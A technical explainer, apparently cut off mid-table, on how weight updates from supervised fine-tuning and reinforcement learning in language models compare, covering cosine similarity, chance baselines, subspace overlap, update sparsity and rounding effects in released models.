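# Comparing the weight updates from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

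## Weight updates, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Its weights, which store what it has learned, are billions of numbers, most of them arranged in matrices. Developers train the model in stages. Pretraining, the longest stage, fits the weights to an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on its own answers, weighted by a reward. A stage's weight update, written ΔW, is the weights after that stage minus the weights before it.

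Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the weight updates from SFT and RL and find them nearly perpendicular. Some researchers conclude that SFT stores knowledge while RL stores a separate skill, which a developer could extract from one model and add to another. It is hard to tell whether the geometry supports this conclusion, because the angle only compares changes to the weights, and a skill has to be identified from the model's behaviour.

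### What a weight matrix does

At each layer, the model's intermediate result is a list of numbers, h, which a weight matrix W turns into another list, Wh. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) studies how training after pretraining changes the weights. It examines seven such matrices per layer: four in the attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and three in the part that processes each position separately. It describes each matrix as a set of routes. Each route responds to one pattern in the input (an input direction), multiplies it by some strength, and produces one pattern in the output (an output direction).

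After a training stage, the layer computes Wh + ΔWh. The update ΔW is a matrix of the same shape as W with its own input and output directions, so we can ask which directions an update uses and how two updates are oriented relative to each other.

### The usual order of training, and some exceptions

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the development of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), continued training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then extended the length of text the models can handle. Their reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, then went through SFT, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RL with verifiable rewards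 (RLVR), where a program checks whether the answer is right. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the stages before SFT took about 47 days, while SFT and the later stages took about nine.

Other developers arrange these stages differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes running SFT and then RL separately for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, and then training a single model to imitate the resulting experts. The models listed in *Represented but misread* (2026) include Apertus 1.5, which goes through RL before DPO, and Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a variant that skips SFT and starts RL from the base model, which has only been pretrained.

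In a sequential comparison, the RL run starts from the SFT model, so the SFT update is the SFT weights minus the base weights, and the RL update is the RL weights minus the SFT weights. In a parallel comparison, both runs start from the same model. The two designs may give different angles between the SFT and RL updates, because a sequential RL run starts from weights that SFT has already changed.

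### The two gradients

Both methods change the weights in many small steps, each computed from a gradient. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in the space of all weights that raises the log-probability of that answer fastest. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, set the two methods next to each other, with E for an average over prompts and answers:

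> SFT: g = E[ ∇ log π(y | x) ], where y comes from a fixed set of expert answers
>
> RL: g = E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ], where y comes from the model itself

One difference is that SFT trains the model on answers written by a person or another model, which may be text that it would almost never produce itself. RL in this form is on-policy, meaning the current model wrote every answer it learns from.

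The other difference is the advantage factor, A, which measures how much better an answer did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. SFT has no such factor, so it raises the probability of every example answer, giving each the same weight. Other answers become less likely only because probabilities have to sum to one.

These differences are smaller than the methods' names suggest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives one gradient formula for both, with a coefficient that is always 1 for SFT. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats SFT as a policy gradient with a baseline of zero, so that every given answer gets the same, maximal advantage. *GFT* (2026) even rewrites SFT as on-policy RL. The model samples its own answers and gets a reward of 1 only when a sample exactly matches the expert's answer, and this reward is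 multiplied by 1/π(y | x). Because the model samples the expert's answer with probability π(y | x), the factor cancels that probability and leaves the SFT gradient. The resulting weights can be extreme. An expert answer that the model would write once in a million tries gets a weight of a million when it appears.

So nothing in the formulas implies that SFT and RL must change different weights. If they do, the difference must come from the source of the answers, the advantages, or practical matters such as the data and the number and size of the steps. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, which *DeepSeekMath* also covers, is one method between the two. It samples answers from the SFT model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest with a coefficient of 1. The answers come from roughly the same source as in RL, except that the sampling model stays fixed, and they are weighted as in SFT.

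### Advantages in GRPO

Much of the work on these updates uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers (64 in the original experiments). Each answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If a checker marks two answers in a group of four right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The advantages sum to zero, as they do in every group.

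The values depend a little on convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by three instead of four when computing the variance gives advantages of about ±0.87 in this example. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for not dividing by the standard deviation at all, which would leave ±0.5.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what such a group does to the weights. Call the gradient ∇ log π for one answer its score. With right-or-wrong rewards and k correct answers out of G, the step for that prompt is exactly

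> g = σ × (mean score of the right answers − mean score of the wrong answers), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

For the group of four, σ is 0.5. If the group is unanimous, with all four answers right or all four wrong, σ is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. SFT, by contrast, keeps raising the probability of an example answer even when the model already solves the problem every time. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight.

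*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, warns that dividing by the standard deviation σ inflates the advantages in lopsided groups, such as seven answers against one. This is true of individual answers, and the odd one out gets an advantage of about 2.65 in size. But by the identity, the lopsided group as a whole still moves the weights less than an even split if the contrast between right and wrong scores is equally large in both, because its σ is only 0.33, against 0.5 for the even split. Dividing by σ only narrows the difference between the two groups' updates.

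### KL divergence and LoRA

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To compare a new model with an old one, we sample answers from the new model and average the log of each answer's probability under the new model minus the log of its probability under the old one. If the old model chose evenly between two answers and the new one chooses 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, which would be the same in both directions.

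RL objectives often include a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the one that RL started from. *DeepSeekMath* uses a coefficient of 0.04. Liu and colleagues omit the penalty because it is meant to keep the model close enough to the reference model for a learned reward model to stay accurate, and a rule-based checker doesn't have that limitation. KL divergence compares the models' outputs, so a small KL divergence is not the same as a small weight update, though explanations of RL's small updates often connect the two.

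Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces how many numbers have to be trained. The developer freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose scaled product is the update. (This A is unrelated to the advantage.) *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) gives the formula ΔW = (α/r)BA, where r is the rank and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The update can then use at most 16 independent input directions and 16 output directions, whatever the training method. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for both SFT and RL, so part of the shape of their updates comes from LoRA.

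### From task vectors to skill vectors

Treating a weight update as a vector that can be added, subtracted and compared goes back to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* by Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022). They subtracted a pretrained model's weights from its weights after fine-tuning on a task, and called the difference a task vector. When they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect. Adding the vectors for two image-classification tasks to one model gave a model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models.

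They also measured cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at a right angle. Vectors for different tasks were typically close to orthogonal, except for related tasks such as two datasets of digits. They speculated that this near-orthogonality is why the vectors add with so little interference. The explanation is reasonable but has limits, since accuracy fell to 91.2% of the specialists' when all eight image tasks were added together. Later researchers worked extensively on methods for resolving interference between task vectors, as *The Reference Matters* (2026) recounts.

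In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2023) instead explain that task arithmetic works when moving along a task's direction in weight space changes the model's behaviour only on that task's inputs. They call this weight disentanglement and trace it to pretraining. It is a property of what the network computes, and the angle between two updates doesn't measure it.

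Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*, applied the idea to SFT and RL. They trained a model on new documents with SFT, continued with RL, and reported that the two updates were nearly orthogonal. They called the RL update a skill vector and added it to other models that had learned different documents by SFT alone.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Tang and colleagues write that the two updates are "nearly orthogonal and reside in disentangled subspaces", and infer that the skill is separable from the knowledge. These are three claims, each of which could be true without the next: the updates are nearly orthogonal, they use different subspaces, and they carry different abilities.

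Perpendicularity is the weakest of them. It means only that one number, the inner product, is close to zero. Qi and colleagues warn that random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are already nearly orthogonal, so a small cosine means little unless it is compared with the value expected by chance. Perpendicularity also isn't unique to comparisons between SFT and RL. Zhu and colleagues find it between RL updates for different reasoning tasks, and *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports it between DPO and SFT updates.

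Two updates use different subspaces if they have no input directions, or no output directions, in common. Perpendicular updates can still share both. For example, if the input is two numbers, one update might copy both to the output, while another copies the first and flips the sign of the second. The entry-by-entry products of the two matrices sum to 1 − 1 = 0, so the updates are perpendicular. But both use every input and output direction, and they produce the same output for the input (1, 0).

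Two abilities are different if one can be changed, moved or removed without affecting the other. Weight updates in separate subspaces don't guarantee this. Qi and colleagues split individual RL updates into perpendicular pieces. One piece stays within the routes of the pretrained matrix but connects them differently, while another uses input or output directions outside those routes. For many of the RL-trained models, adding back either piece alone recovered much of the improvement in mathematics, so the two pieces carried largely the same ability in those models despite being perpendicular.

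## Measuring the angle and overlap between two updates

Studies that call SFT and RL updates nearly orthogonal mostly rely on cosine similarity. Researchers also count which weights changed, compare the strongest directions of two updates, and express updates in coordinates taken from the pretrained matrix. These measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of updates, and all of them are hard to interpret unless we know what value unrelated updates would give.

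### Cosine similarity

For two updates A and B to the same weight matrix, the cosine is

> cos(A, B) = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖), where ‖A‖ = √(Σ Aᵢⱼ²)

The length ‖A‖, also called the Frobenius norm, is the length of the vector formed by listing all the entries of the matrix A. The formula divides by the length of each update, so the cosine does not depend on their sizes. Shrinking the RL update to a hundredth of its length, for example, leaves its cosine with the SFT update unchanged.

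A language model has hundreds of weight matrices, and studies combine them in different ways. Tang and colleagues average the cosines of the individual matrices, and Qi and colleagues take the median. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* joins all the matrices into one vector, so the matrices with the largest updates dominate the result. A summary value can hide differences between matrices. If the cosine is +0.2 in half of the matrices and −0.2 in the other half, the average is zero, although the two updates are related in every matrix.

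### The chance level

Suppose B points in a random direction, unrelated to A. We can rotate the coordinates so that A lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length one. If the matrix has n entries, the squares of the n coordinates sum to 1. Because the direction is random, each square has the same average, which must be 1/n. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n.

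A 3,584 by 3,584 matrix, such as the query matrix in the attention part of Qwen2.5-7B, has about 12.8 million entries, so the cosine between two independent random updates to it has a standard deviation of 0.00028. A cosine of 0.01 is therefore about 36 standard deviations above the mean expected by chance, even though it corresponds to an angle of 89.4° and would look like zero on most plots. An average or median over many matrices varies even less, and Qi and colleagues allow for this by computing the same median for random updates with the same matrix shapes. A cosine outside the range expected by chance shows that the updates are not independent random directions, but not that they are similar.

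This calculation assumes that a random update spreads evenly over the whole matrix. If both updates lie in the same 1% of entries, only about 128,000 entries matter, and the standard deviation is ten times larger, at 0.0028. Tang and colleagues report average cosines of about −0.002 between SFT and RL updates on three benchmarks. For a single matrix of this size, a cosine of −0.002 would be about seven standard deviations below zero if the updates were spread evenly, and less than one if they lay in the same 1% of entries.

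The larger value applies only when the updates change the same entries. If each update changed its own random 1% of the entries, both would change about one entry in 10,000, and the standard deviation would return to 0.00028. Sharing directions also raises the standard deviation. Two random updates that use the same 16 input and 16 output directions can differ in only 256 numbers, so their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/16, or about 0.06. A fairer baseline would keep the size of every entry and randomly flip the signs of the entries in one update. The standard deviation of the cosine is then √(Σ aᵢ²bᵢ²), where aᵢ and bᵢ are the entries after scaling both updates to length one.

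### Two runs of the same training

At the other end of the scale, it is tempting to assume that two updates which teach the same thing have a cosine near 1. But if we repeat a training run with a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples and the answers sampled in RL, we get a different update. Write the two as

> A = S + N₁ and B = S + N₂

where S is the part that both runs share, and N₁ and N₂ are independent of S and of each other. In so many dimensions the independent parts are almost perpendicular, so the inner product is close to ‖S‖². If N₁ and N₂ are equally long, the cosine is the shared part's fraction of each update's squared length. When that fraction is 10%, two runs of identical training have a cosine of about 0.1.

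If two different kinds of training have shared fractions f₁ and f₂, and the cosine between their shared parts is c, the measured cosine is about c√(f₁f₂). The repeat-run cosines therefore limit how large a cosine we could observe between the two kinds. We call N₁ and N₂ "noise" only because they differ between runs. They may still be useful, if the model can learn the same thing through different weights.

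Altaf (2026) measured such pairs in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. The study trained two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code, then repeated each run with a new seed and a new sample of the same kind of data. The last two columns show the overlap of the strongest output directions.

| Pair of updates | Cosine, Qwen | Cosine, SmolLM2 | Overlap, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 |
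| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions, two runs | 0.189 | 0.420 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, two runs | 0.080 | 0.329 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Code, two runs | 0.083 | 0.337 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Instructions and code | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

For Qwen, the ceiling on the cosine between the instruction and Wikipedia updates is √(0.189 × 0.080), or about 0.12. The measured 0.006 is about 5% of that, so the two updates are much less alike than those from repeat runs. Supervised training on two kinds of text, with no RL, already gives cosines below 0.01, so a value that low doesn't by itself show a difference between SFT and RL.

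The repeat-run values depend on the data as well as the seed, because Altaf changed both. A longer code run reused 97% of the first run's examples, and the cosine between the two runs' updates was 0.45 on Qwen and 0.68 on SmolLM2.

With LoRA, the cosine between two updates also depends on the random initialization. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* reports cosines from 0.07 to 0.36 between SFT runs that differed only in their seed, with the lowest value at the lowest learning rate. Yet averaging the two updates raised the loss by only 0.004, so in practice the runs had found the same solution. LoRA starts from a random matrix that largely determines which inputs the update responds to. The strongest output directions of the two runs had a cosine of 0.99, while the strongest input directions had a cosine of only 0.07. For updates with a single input and a single output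 direction, the overall cosine is the product of these two, which is again 0.07.

With the same seed, the updates from SFT and rejection sampling fine-tuning had a cosine of 0.996. Some of that agreement comes from the shared random initialization. In a study that compares SFT with RL under LoRA, the cosine can therefore be high or low partly because of the choice of seeds.

Tang and colleagues answer the objection about high dimensions with a different control, comparing updates from the same method on different documents. The average cosine is 0.031 between two SFT updates and 0.026 between two RL updates, so not every pair of updates in their models is as close to perpendicular as SFT and RL. But they didn't repeat any runs with the same method and documents, so we don't know the highest cosine to expect.

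### Orthogonal updates with the same inputs and outputs

Perpendicular updates can share all their inputs and outputs, as in the earlier example of one update that copies two numbers and another that flips the sign of the second. As matrices, the two are

> A = [1 0; 0 1] and B = [1 0; 0 −1]

The matrices [1 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows, also have an inner product of zero, but they have no input or output in common. The cosine is zero for both this pair and the previous pair, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

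The inner product of A and B is the sum of the diagonal entries of AᵀB, so it can be zero even when AᵀB isn't. In the example, AᵀB is [1 0; 0 −1], whose diagonal sums to zero. A and B write to perpendicular sets of outputs only if every entry of AᵀB is zero. (For inputs, the same is true of ABᵀ.) For 3,584 by 3,584 matrices, that means 12.8 million entries must be zero, whereas a cosine of zero only requires the diagonal to sum to zero.

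Most updates from full fine-tuning can't occupy disjoint subspaces, because their rank is too high. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent input or output directions it uses. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports average ranks above 99% of the maximum for the updates of four models trained with GRPO, DPO and related methods. Two square matrices of full rank both use every available direction. Anyone claiming that SFT and RL use different subspaces therefore has to mean the strongest directions, and has to say how many of them count.

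### Stable rank and principal angles

The singular value decomposition (SVD) ranks an update's directions by strength. It writes the update as a sum of routes,

> ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ an output direction and σᵢ the strength, or singular value, of the route between them. The squared strengths sum to the squared length of the update. Ordinary rank counts every route with a nonzero strength, however weak. Stable rank instead divides the total by the strongest:

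> stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with strengths of 3, 1, 1 and 1 has a rank of 4 but a stable rank of 12/9, or about 1.3. According to Altaf, the stable rank of a random m by n matrix is close to mn/(√m + √n)², which is a quarter of the side length if the matrix is square.

The choice between the two kinds of measure affects how random an update looks. In Altaf's instruction-tuning update for Qwen, 97% of the singular values exceed 1% of the largest, against 99.6% in a random matrix, so by this measure the update looks almost random. But its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than a random matrix's. Both descriptions are correct because the update has a few large singular values and a long tail of small ones.

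Stable rank describes the shape of one update but not its direction. Altaf's updates from training on instructions, Wikipedia and code have nearly the same stable rank on Qwen, although they are almost perpendicular to each other.

Principal angles compare the directions of two updates, using the k strongest output directions of each. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any combination of directions from one set and any combination from the other. The second is the smallest angle between combinations perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to k. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) gives the calculation. The two sets of directions form the columns of matrices Q₁ and Q₂, and the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the angles. An angle of 0° means the two sets share a direction, and 90° means a direction in one set has no counterpart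 in the other. Input directions need a separate calculation.

In the two-by-two example, both principal angles are 0° although the cosine of the updates is 0. Altaf's results also show subspaces overlapping in trained models when the cosine is near 0. The overlap in the table is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between the 16 strongest output directions, so 1 means identical subspaces. Random subspaces would give 0.02 to 0.04. Updates from different kinds of data overlap by 0.12 to 0.22, several times more than chance, while their cosines stay below 0.01. Altaf attributes the overlap to directions that fine-tuning uses in general.

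Principal angles ignore the sign of an update, since an update and its negative have the same subspaces. Altaf ran DPO with the real preference labels, and again with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. The subspaces of the two updates overlapped by 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two ordinary DPO runs. The cosine separated the two cases better, at 0.040 between the real-label and swapped-label updates and 0.084 between the two ordinary runs.

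It also matters which of the k angles a study reports, because a single direction in one update with no counterpart in the other is enough to bring the largest angle to 90°. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* finds a median of 90° for the largest of ten angles between SFT and DPO updates. It concludes that the updates are orthogonal at every index, but the largest angle alone can't show that. The median smallest angle was about 55°, whereas random subspaces of that size would give roughly 80°, so the two updates overlap more than random subspaces would.

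If k, the number of singular vectors kept, is too large, the angles stop being informative. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes keeping all singular vectors. By the standard formula, the angles between any two full-rank square matrices are then all 0°, because both sets of singular vectors span the whole space.

That study also compares a weight matrix before and after training. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does the same, using only the top k directions. This comparison measures how far training has rotated the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix. It doesn't measure the overlap between two updates, because two small updates would both cause little rotation whether they were identical or perpendicular.

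### Which weights changed

Update sparsity is the share of stored weights that a training stage leaves unchanged, within some tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues count a weight as unchanged if it moved by at most 0.00001. *The Path Not Taken* instead allows 0.1% of the weight's own size, because bfloat16, the usual storage format, has wider gaps between larger numbers. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

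To compare two runs, we can ask which share of the weights changed in the first run also changed in the second. If the second run changed a share q of all weights, chance gives q. The Jaccard overlap instead divides the number of weights changed in both runs by the number changed in at least one. If the runs changed shares p and q at random positions, chance gives

> pq / (p + q − pq)

Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different seeds, and each run changed 36.7% of the weights. Of the weights changed in the first run, 60.5% also changed in the second, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. The same counts give a Jaccard overlap of 0.43, compared with 0.22 expected by chance.

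The chance level rises quickly as updates become denser. For one set of query weights, *The Path Not Taken* reports an average Jaccard overlap of 0.58 between five RL runs from the same model. Chance alone would give 0.43, since each run changed roughly 60% of those weights. Even this baseline is probably too low. Small weights register changes more easily because the gaps between storable numbers are finer there, so two unrelated runs from the same model would overlap more than the formula predicts.

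These counts don't include the sign or size of a change, so an update and its negative have a Jaccard overlap of 1 but a cosine of −1. Two updates with no changed position in common have a cosine of exactly zero, but they can still change the same outputs, for example when each changes a different entry in the same row.

### Coordinates from the pretrained matrix

Qi and colleagues describe an update by what it does to the routes of the pretrained matrix. They take the SVD of that matrix, W = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are its output and input directions, and compute

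> P = Uᵀ ΔW V

The entry Pᵢⱼ is the strength with which the update connects pretrained input direction j to pretrained output direction i. The update then splits into three parts:

> diagonal: U diag(P) Vᵀ
>
> off-diagonal: U (P − diag(P)) Vᵀ
>
> out-of-frame: ΔW − U P Vᵀ

Here diag(P) keeps the diagonal of P and sets everything else to zero. The diagonal part makes existing routes stronger or weaker. The off-diagonal part connects the input of one route to the output of another, and the out-of-frame part uses directions that the pretrained matrix doesn't use. The three parts are mutually perpendicular, so their squared lengths sum to the squared length of the whole update.

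The out-of-frame part depends on the matrix's shape. An m by n matrix has min(m, n) routes, so a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs leaves 6,912 output directions unused. A square matrix of full rank leaves none unused, so its out-of-frame part is zero.

On average, a random update would put a fraction min(m, n)/max(m, n) of its squared length inside the frame and 1/max(m, n) on the diagonal. For the 11,008 by 4,096 shape, that is 37% inside the frame, 63% outside, and about 0.01% on the diagonal. Each layer of OLMo 2 7B has three matrices with these dimensions and four square ones, so a random update would average 27% outside the frame. Qi and colleagues measure 26% to 27% for the model's SFT, DPO and RL updates, and note that shape mostly determines this share. The share on the diagonal should also be compared with chance, because even 1% is dozens of times what a random update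 would put there.

To compare two updates, they take the cosine between the off-diagonal parts of the updates' P matrices. For a square matrix, this adds little to the ordinary cosine, because U and V only rotate the coordinates and the only difference is the missing diagonal. For other shapes, it also leaves out everything outside the frame, which can be most of the update. Two updates could therefore have an off-diagonal cosine of zero and still agree closely outside the frame.

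The off-diagonal part also mixes changes to the strongest pretrained directions with changes to the weakest. *GCPO* (2026), which studies instability in RL training, separates them by dividing an update into four blocks, according to whether the input side and the output side lie among the top k pretrained directions. If the top k make up 10% of the directions on each side, a random update puts 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of its squared length in the block that avoids these principal directions on both sides. The claim that an update lies mostly outside the principal directions is therefore weak unless this block's share is clearly higher than it would be for a random update.

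*GCPO* applies the measure to single training steps, because the total update can hide short episodes in which the updates move into the principal directions. Every measure of ΔW has this limitation, since the difference between the first and last weights does not show changes that training makes and later reverses.

### When both updates contain the same offset

All of these measures require the right starting model. Suppose that SFT and RL both started from W₀, but a researcher subtracts some other model's weights instead. Both measured updates then contain the difference D between the two starting models, and become A + D and B + D. If A, B and D are mutually perpendicular, the measured cosine is

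> ‖D‖² / √((‖A‖² + ‖D‖²)(‖B‖² + ‖D‖²))

If two perpendicular updates and D are all the same length, the updates appear to have a cosine of 0.5. If D is three times as long as each update, the cosine appears to be 0.9.

In a sequential comparison, using the wrong base model affects only the SFT update, making it longer and pulling the cosine towards zero. Using the wrong SFT checkpoint adds the same error to both updates with opposite signs, which pushes the cosine below zero.

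Two updates can also share a real offset that reflects neither task. Weight decay, for example, shrinks all weights a little at every step, whatever the training data, so the updates from two runs that use it have a component in common.

Qi and colleagues report one striking exception, a cosine of 0.98 between the SFT and RL updates to a 14-billion-parameter model. The cosine is probably this high because both updates were measured from the wrong starting model, though Qi and colleagues attribute it to matched data and compute. They list the starting model for both runs as Qwen3-14B, which had already been through post-training. But *The Path Not Taken* lists the pretrained Qwen3-14B-Base for the same two models, and finds that 68% of the RL model's stored weights are identical to that base model's. That would be very unlikely if RL had started from another model.

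The sizes of the two updates fit as well. Qi and colleagues report an RL update that is 8.25% of the length of the weights, whereas most of their other RL runs from a base model changed the weights by 0.5% or less. Their SFT update is 8.4%. If the RL update is almost entirely offset, and the SFT update is the same offset plus a perpendicular part, the cosine formula reduces to about 8.25/8.4, or 0.98.

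Altaf found a different kind of mismatch in the public files of OLMo 2 1B. The cosine between the complete weights of the SFT model and those of the main base release was 0.00, so the two don't share a random initialization. The SFT model's cosine with an intermediate pretraining checkpoint was 0.995. The stable rank did not reveal the mismatch, because it was almost the same for the difference between the unrelated models as for the real SFT update. Altaf recommends checking the cosine of the complete weights before measuring any update. Counting identical stored weights would have detected the Qwen3 case, but the cosine check would not, because an offset of about 8% still leaves a cosine of 0.997.

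## Released models: how large, sparse and spread out the updates are

Many developers publish a model's weights before and after each training stage, so anyone can compute that stage's update by subtracting one set from the other. The SFT and RL runs differ in data, learning rate and length as well as in method, so a difference between their updates may have little to do with the method.

### Size

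Qi and colleagues measure each update's length as a fraction of the length of the weights it started from. In the ten models in their collection that went through SFT and then RL or DPO, the SFT updates range from 0.6% to 29%, and the later updates from 0.03% to 0.7%. SFT moved the weights about five times as far as DPO did in Mistral-7B, and well over a hundred times as far as the later stage did in Qwen3-8B.

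RL that starts directly from a base model also moves the weights very little, by 0.1% to 0.5% in four runs. Two other runs appear to have moved them by about 8%, but both figures probably come from subtracting the wrong starting model. One of these runs belongs to the 14-billion-parameter pair discussed above. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), who trained that pair, confirm in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that both runs in the pair started from Qwen3-14B-Base. The other run trained a web research agent. Qi and colleagues list its starting model as Qwen3-8B-Base, but Zhu and colleagues, in *The Path Not Taken*, list Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training.

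A small update can change behaviour a lot. RL applied directly to the base model MiMo-7B moved its weights by 0.2% and raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 9.6 to 49.7. SFT on the same base model moved the weights by 19% and raised the score to 65.6.

### Share of weights left unchanged

With their tolerance of 0.00001, Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged across ten models. DeepSeekMath 7B, trained with GRPO, had the lowest figure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 86% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL without any SFT. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the three models they examined, Eurus-2-7B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 3.

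Six of the ten models counted as RL learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, through DPO and related methods. The other four learned from answers they sampled during training, and 68.5% to 86% of their weights were unchanged. An appendix lists one more preference-trained model, with 53% unchanged, so the lower end of the full range depends on which models are included.

The tolerance matters more for some models than for others. When Mukherjee and colleagues tightened it to 0.00000001, sparsity fell only from 68.5% to 68.1% for DeepSeekMath. But it fell from 96% to 72% for Eurus-7B, trained with a preference method called KTO, and from 81% to 52% for a Mistral model trained with the RL algorithm PPO.

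Zhu and colleagues object to any fixed tolerance because bfloat16 numbers are unevenly spaced. Around 0.001, neighbouring numbers are only 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can move to the next one and still count as unchanged under the 0.00001 rule. Their relative tolerance in effect requires the stored value to be identical. By this measure, 36% to 92% of weights are unchanged in twelve RL models, compared with 0.6%, 2.8% and 18.8% in three SFT models. RL updates still look sparser than SFT updates, but less sparse than in the earlier study.

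Even in the earlier study, the sparsity of an update did not depend only on whether the model was trained with SFT or RL. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 69% of weights were unchanged in a model trained only through repeated rounds of SFT on its own correct answers, compared with about 8% in Zephyr-7B, which was trained with DPO. Zephyr's DPO update was also the largest of the post-SFT updates that Qi and colleagues measured, at 0.7%.

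### How rounding hides small changes

A bfloat16 number has only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.01, the storable numbers are 0.00006 apart, so a weight there has to move by about 0.00003 before its stored value changes. Zhu and colleagues train with a learning rate of 0.000001, and their optimizer, AdamW, moves a weight by roughly that much per step at most. The weight therefore needs about 30 steps in the same direction before the stored value changes.

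This probably explains an exception that Mukherjee and colleagues noticed. RL leaves a similar share of the weights unchanged in nearly every layer and matrix, but it almost never changes the layer normalization weights, which rescale intermediate results. Layer normalization weights are typically much larger than other weights. The next storable number above 1 is 1.0078, so at the same learning rate a weight of 1 would need almost 4,000 steps in one direction to reach it.

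Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate to test whether rounding was hiding changes, and most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite concurrent work in which storing the weights in the more precise float32 format removed most of the sparsity but did not improve performance.

However, they do not attribute the unchanged weights to precision alone. Their training software keeps the optimizer's running totals and accumulates gradients in float32, so it does not discard small contributions as they arrive. They argue that if a weight still looks unchanged at the end, RL's updates to it must have been consistently small. They conclude that RL persistently concentrates its updates in certain regions of each matrix, which they attribute to the structure of the pretrained model.

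Sparsity on its own doesn't require such a preference, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve, and that the update is random, also bell-shaped, and unrelated to the weights. A change disappears in rounding if it is smaller than half the gap between storable numbers, which is 0.20% to 0.39% of the weight's size, or about 0.28% on average. If the update's length is a fraction r of the length of the weights, then

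> share unchanged ≈ (2/π) arctan(0.0028 / r)

The table applies this formula to update sizes from Qi and colleagues. The measured shares come from Zhu and colleagues, except those for DeepSeekMath and Eurus-2, which are Mukherjee and colleagues' figures at the tightest tolerance.

| Model and stage | Update size | Predicted unchanged | Measured unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B, SFT | 29% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
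| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, SFT | 19% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
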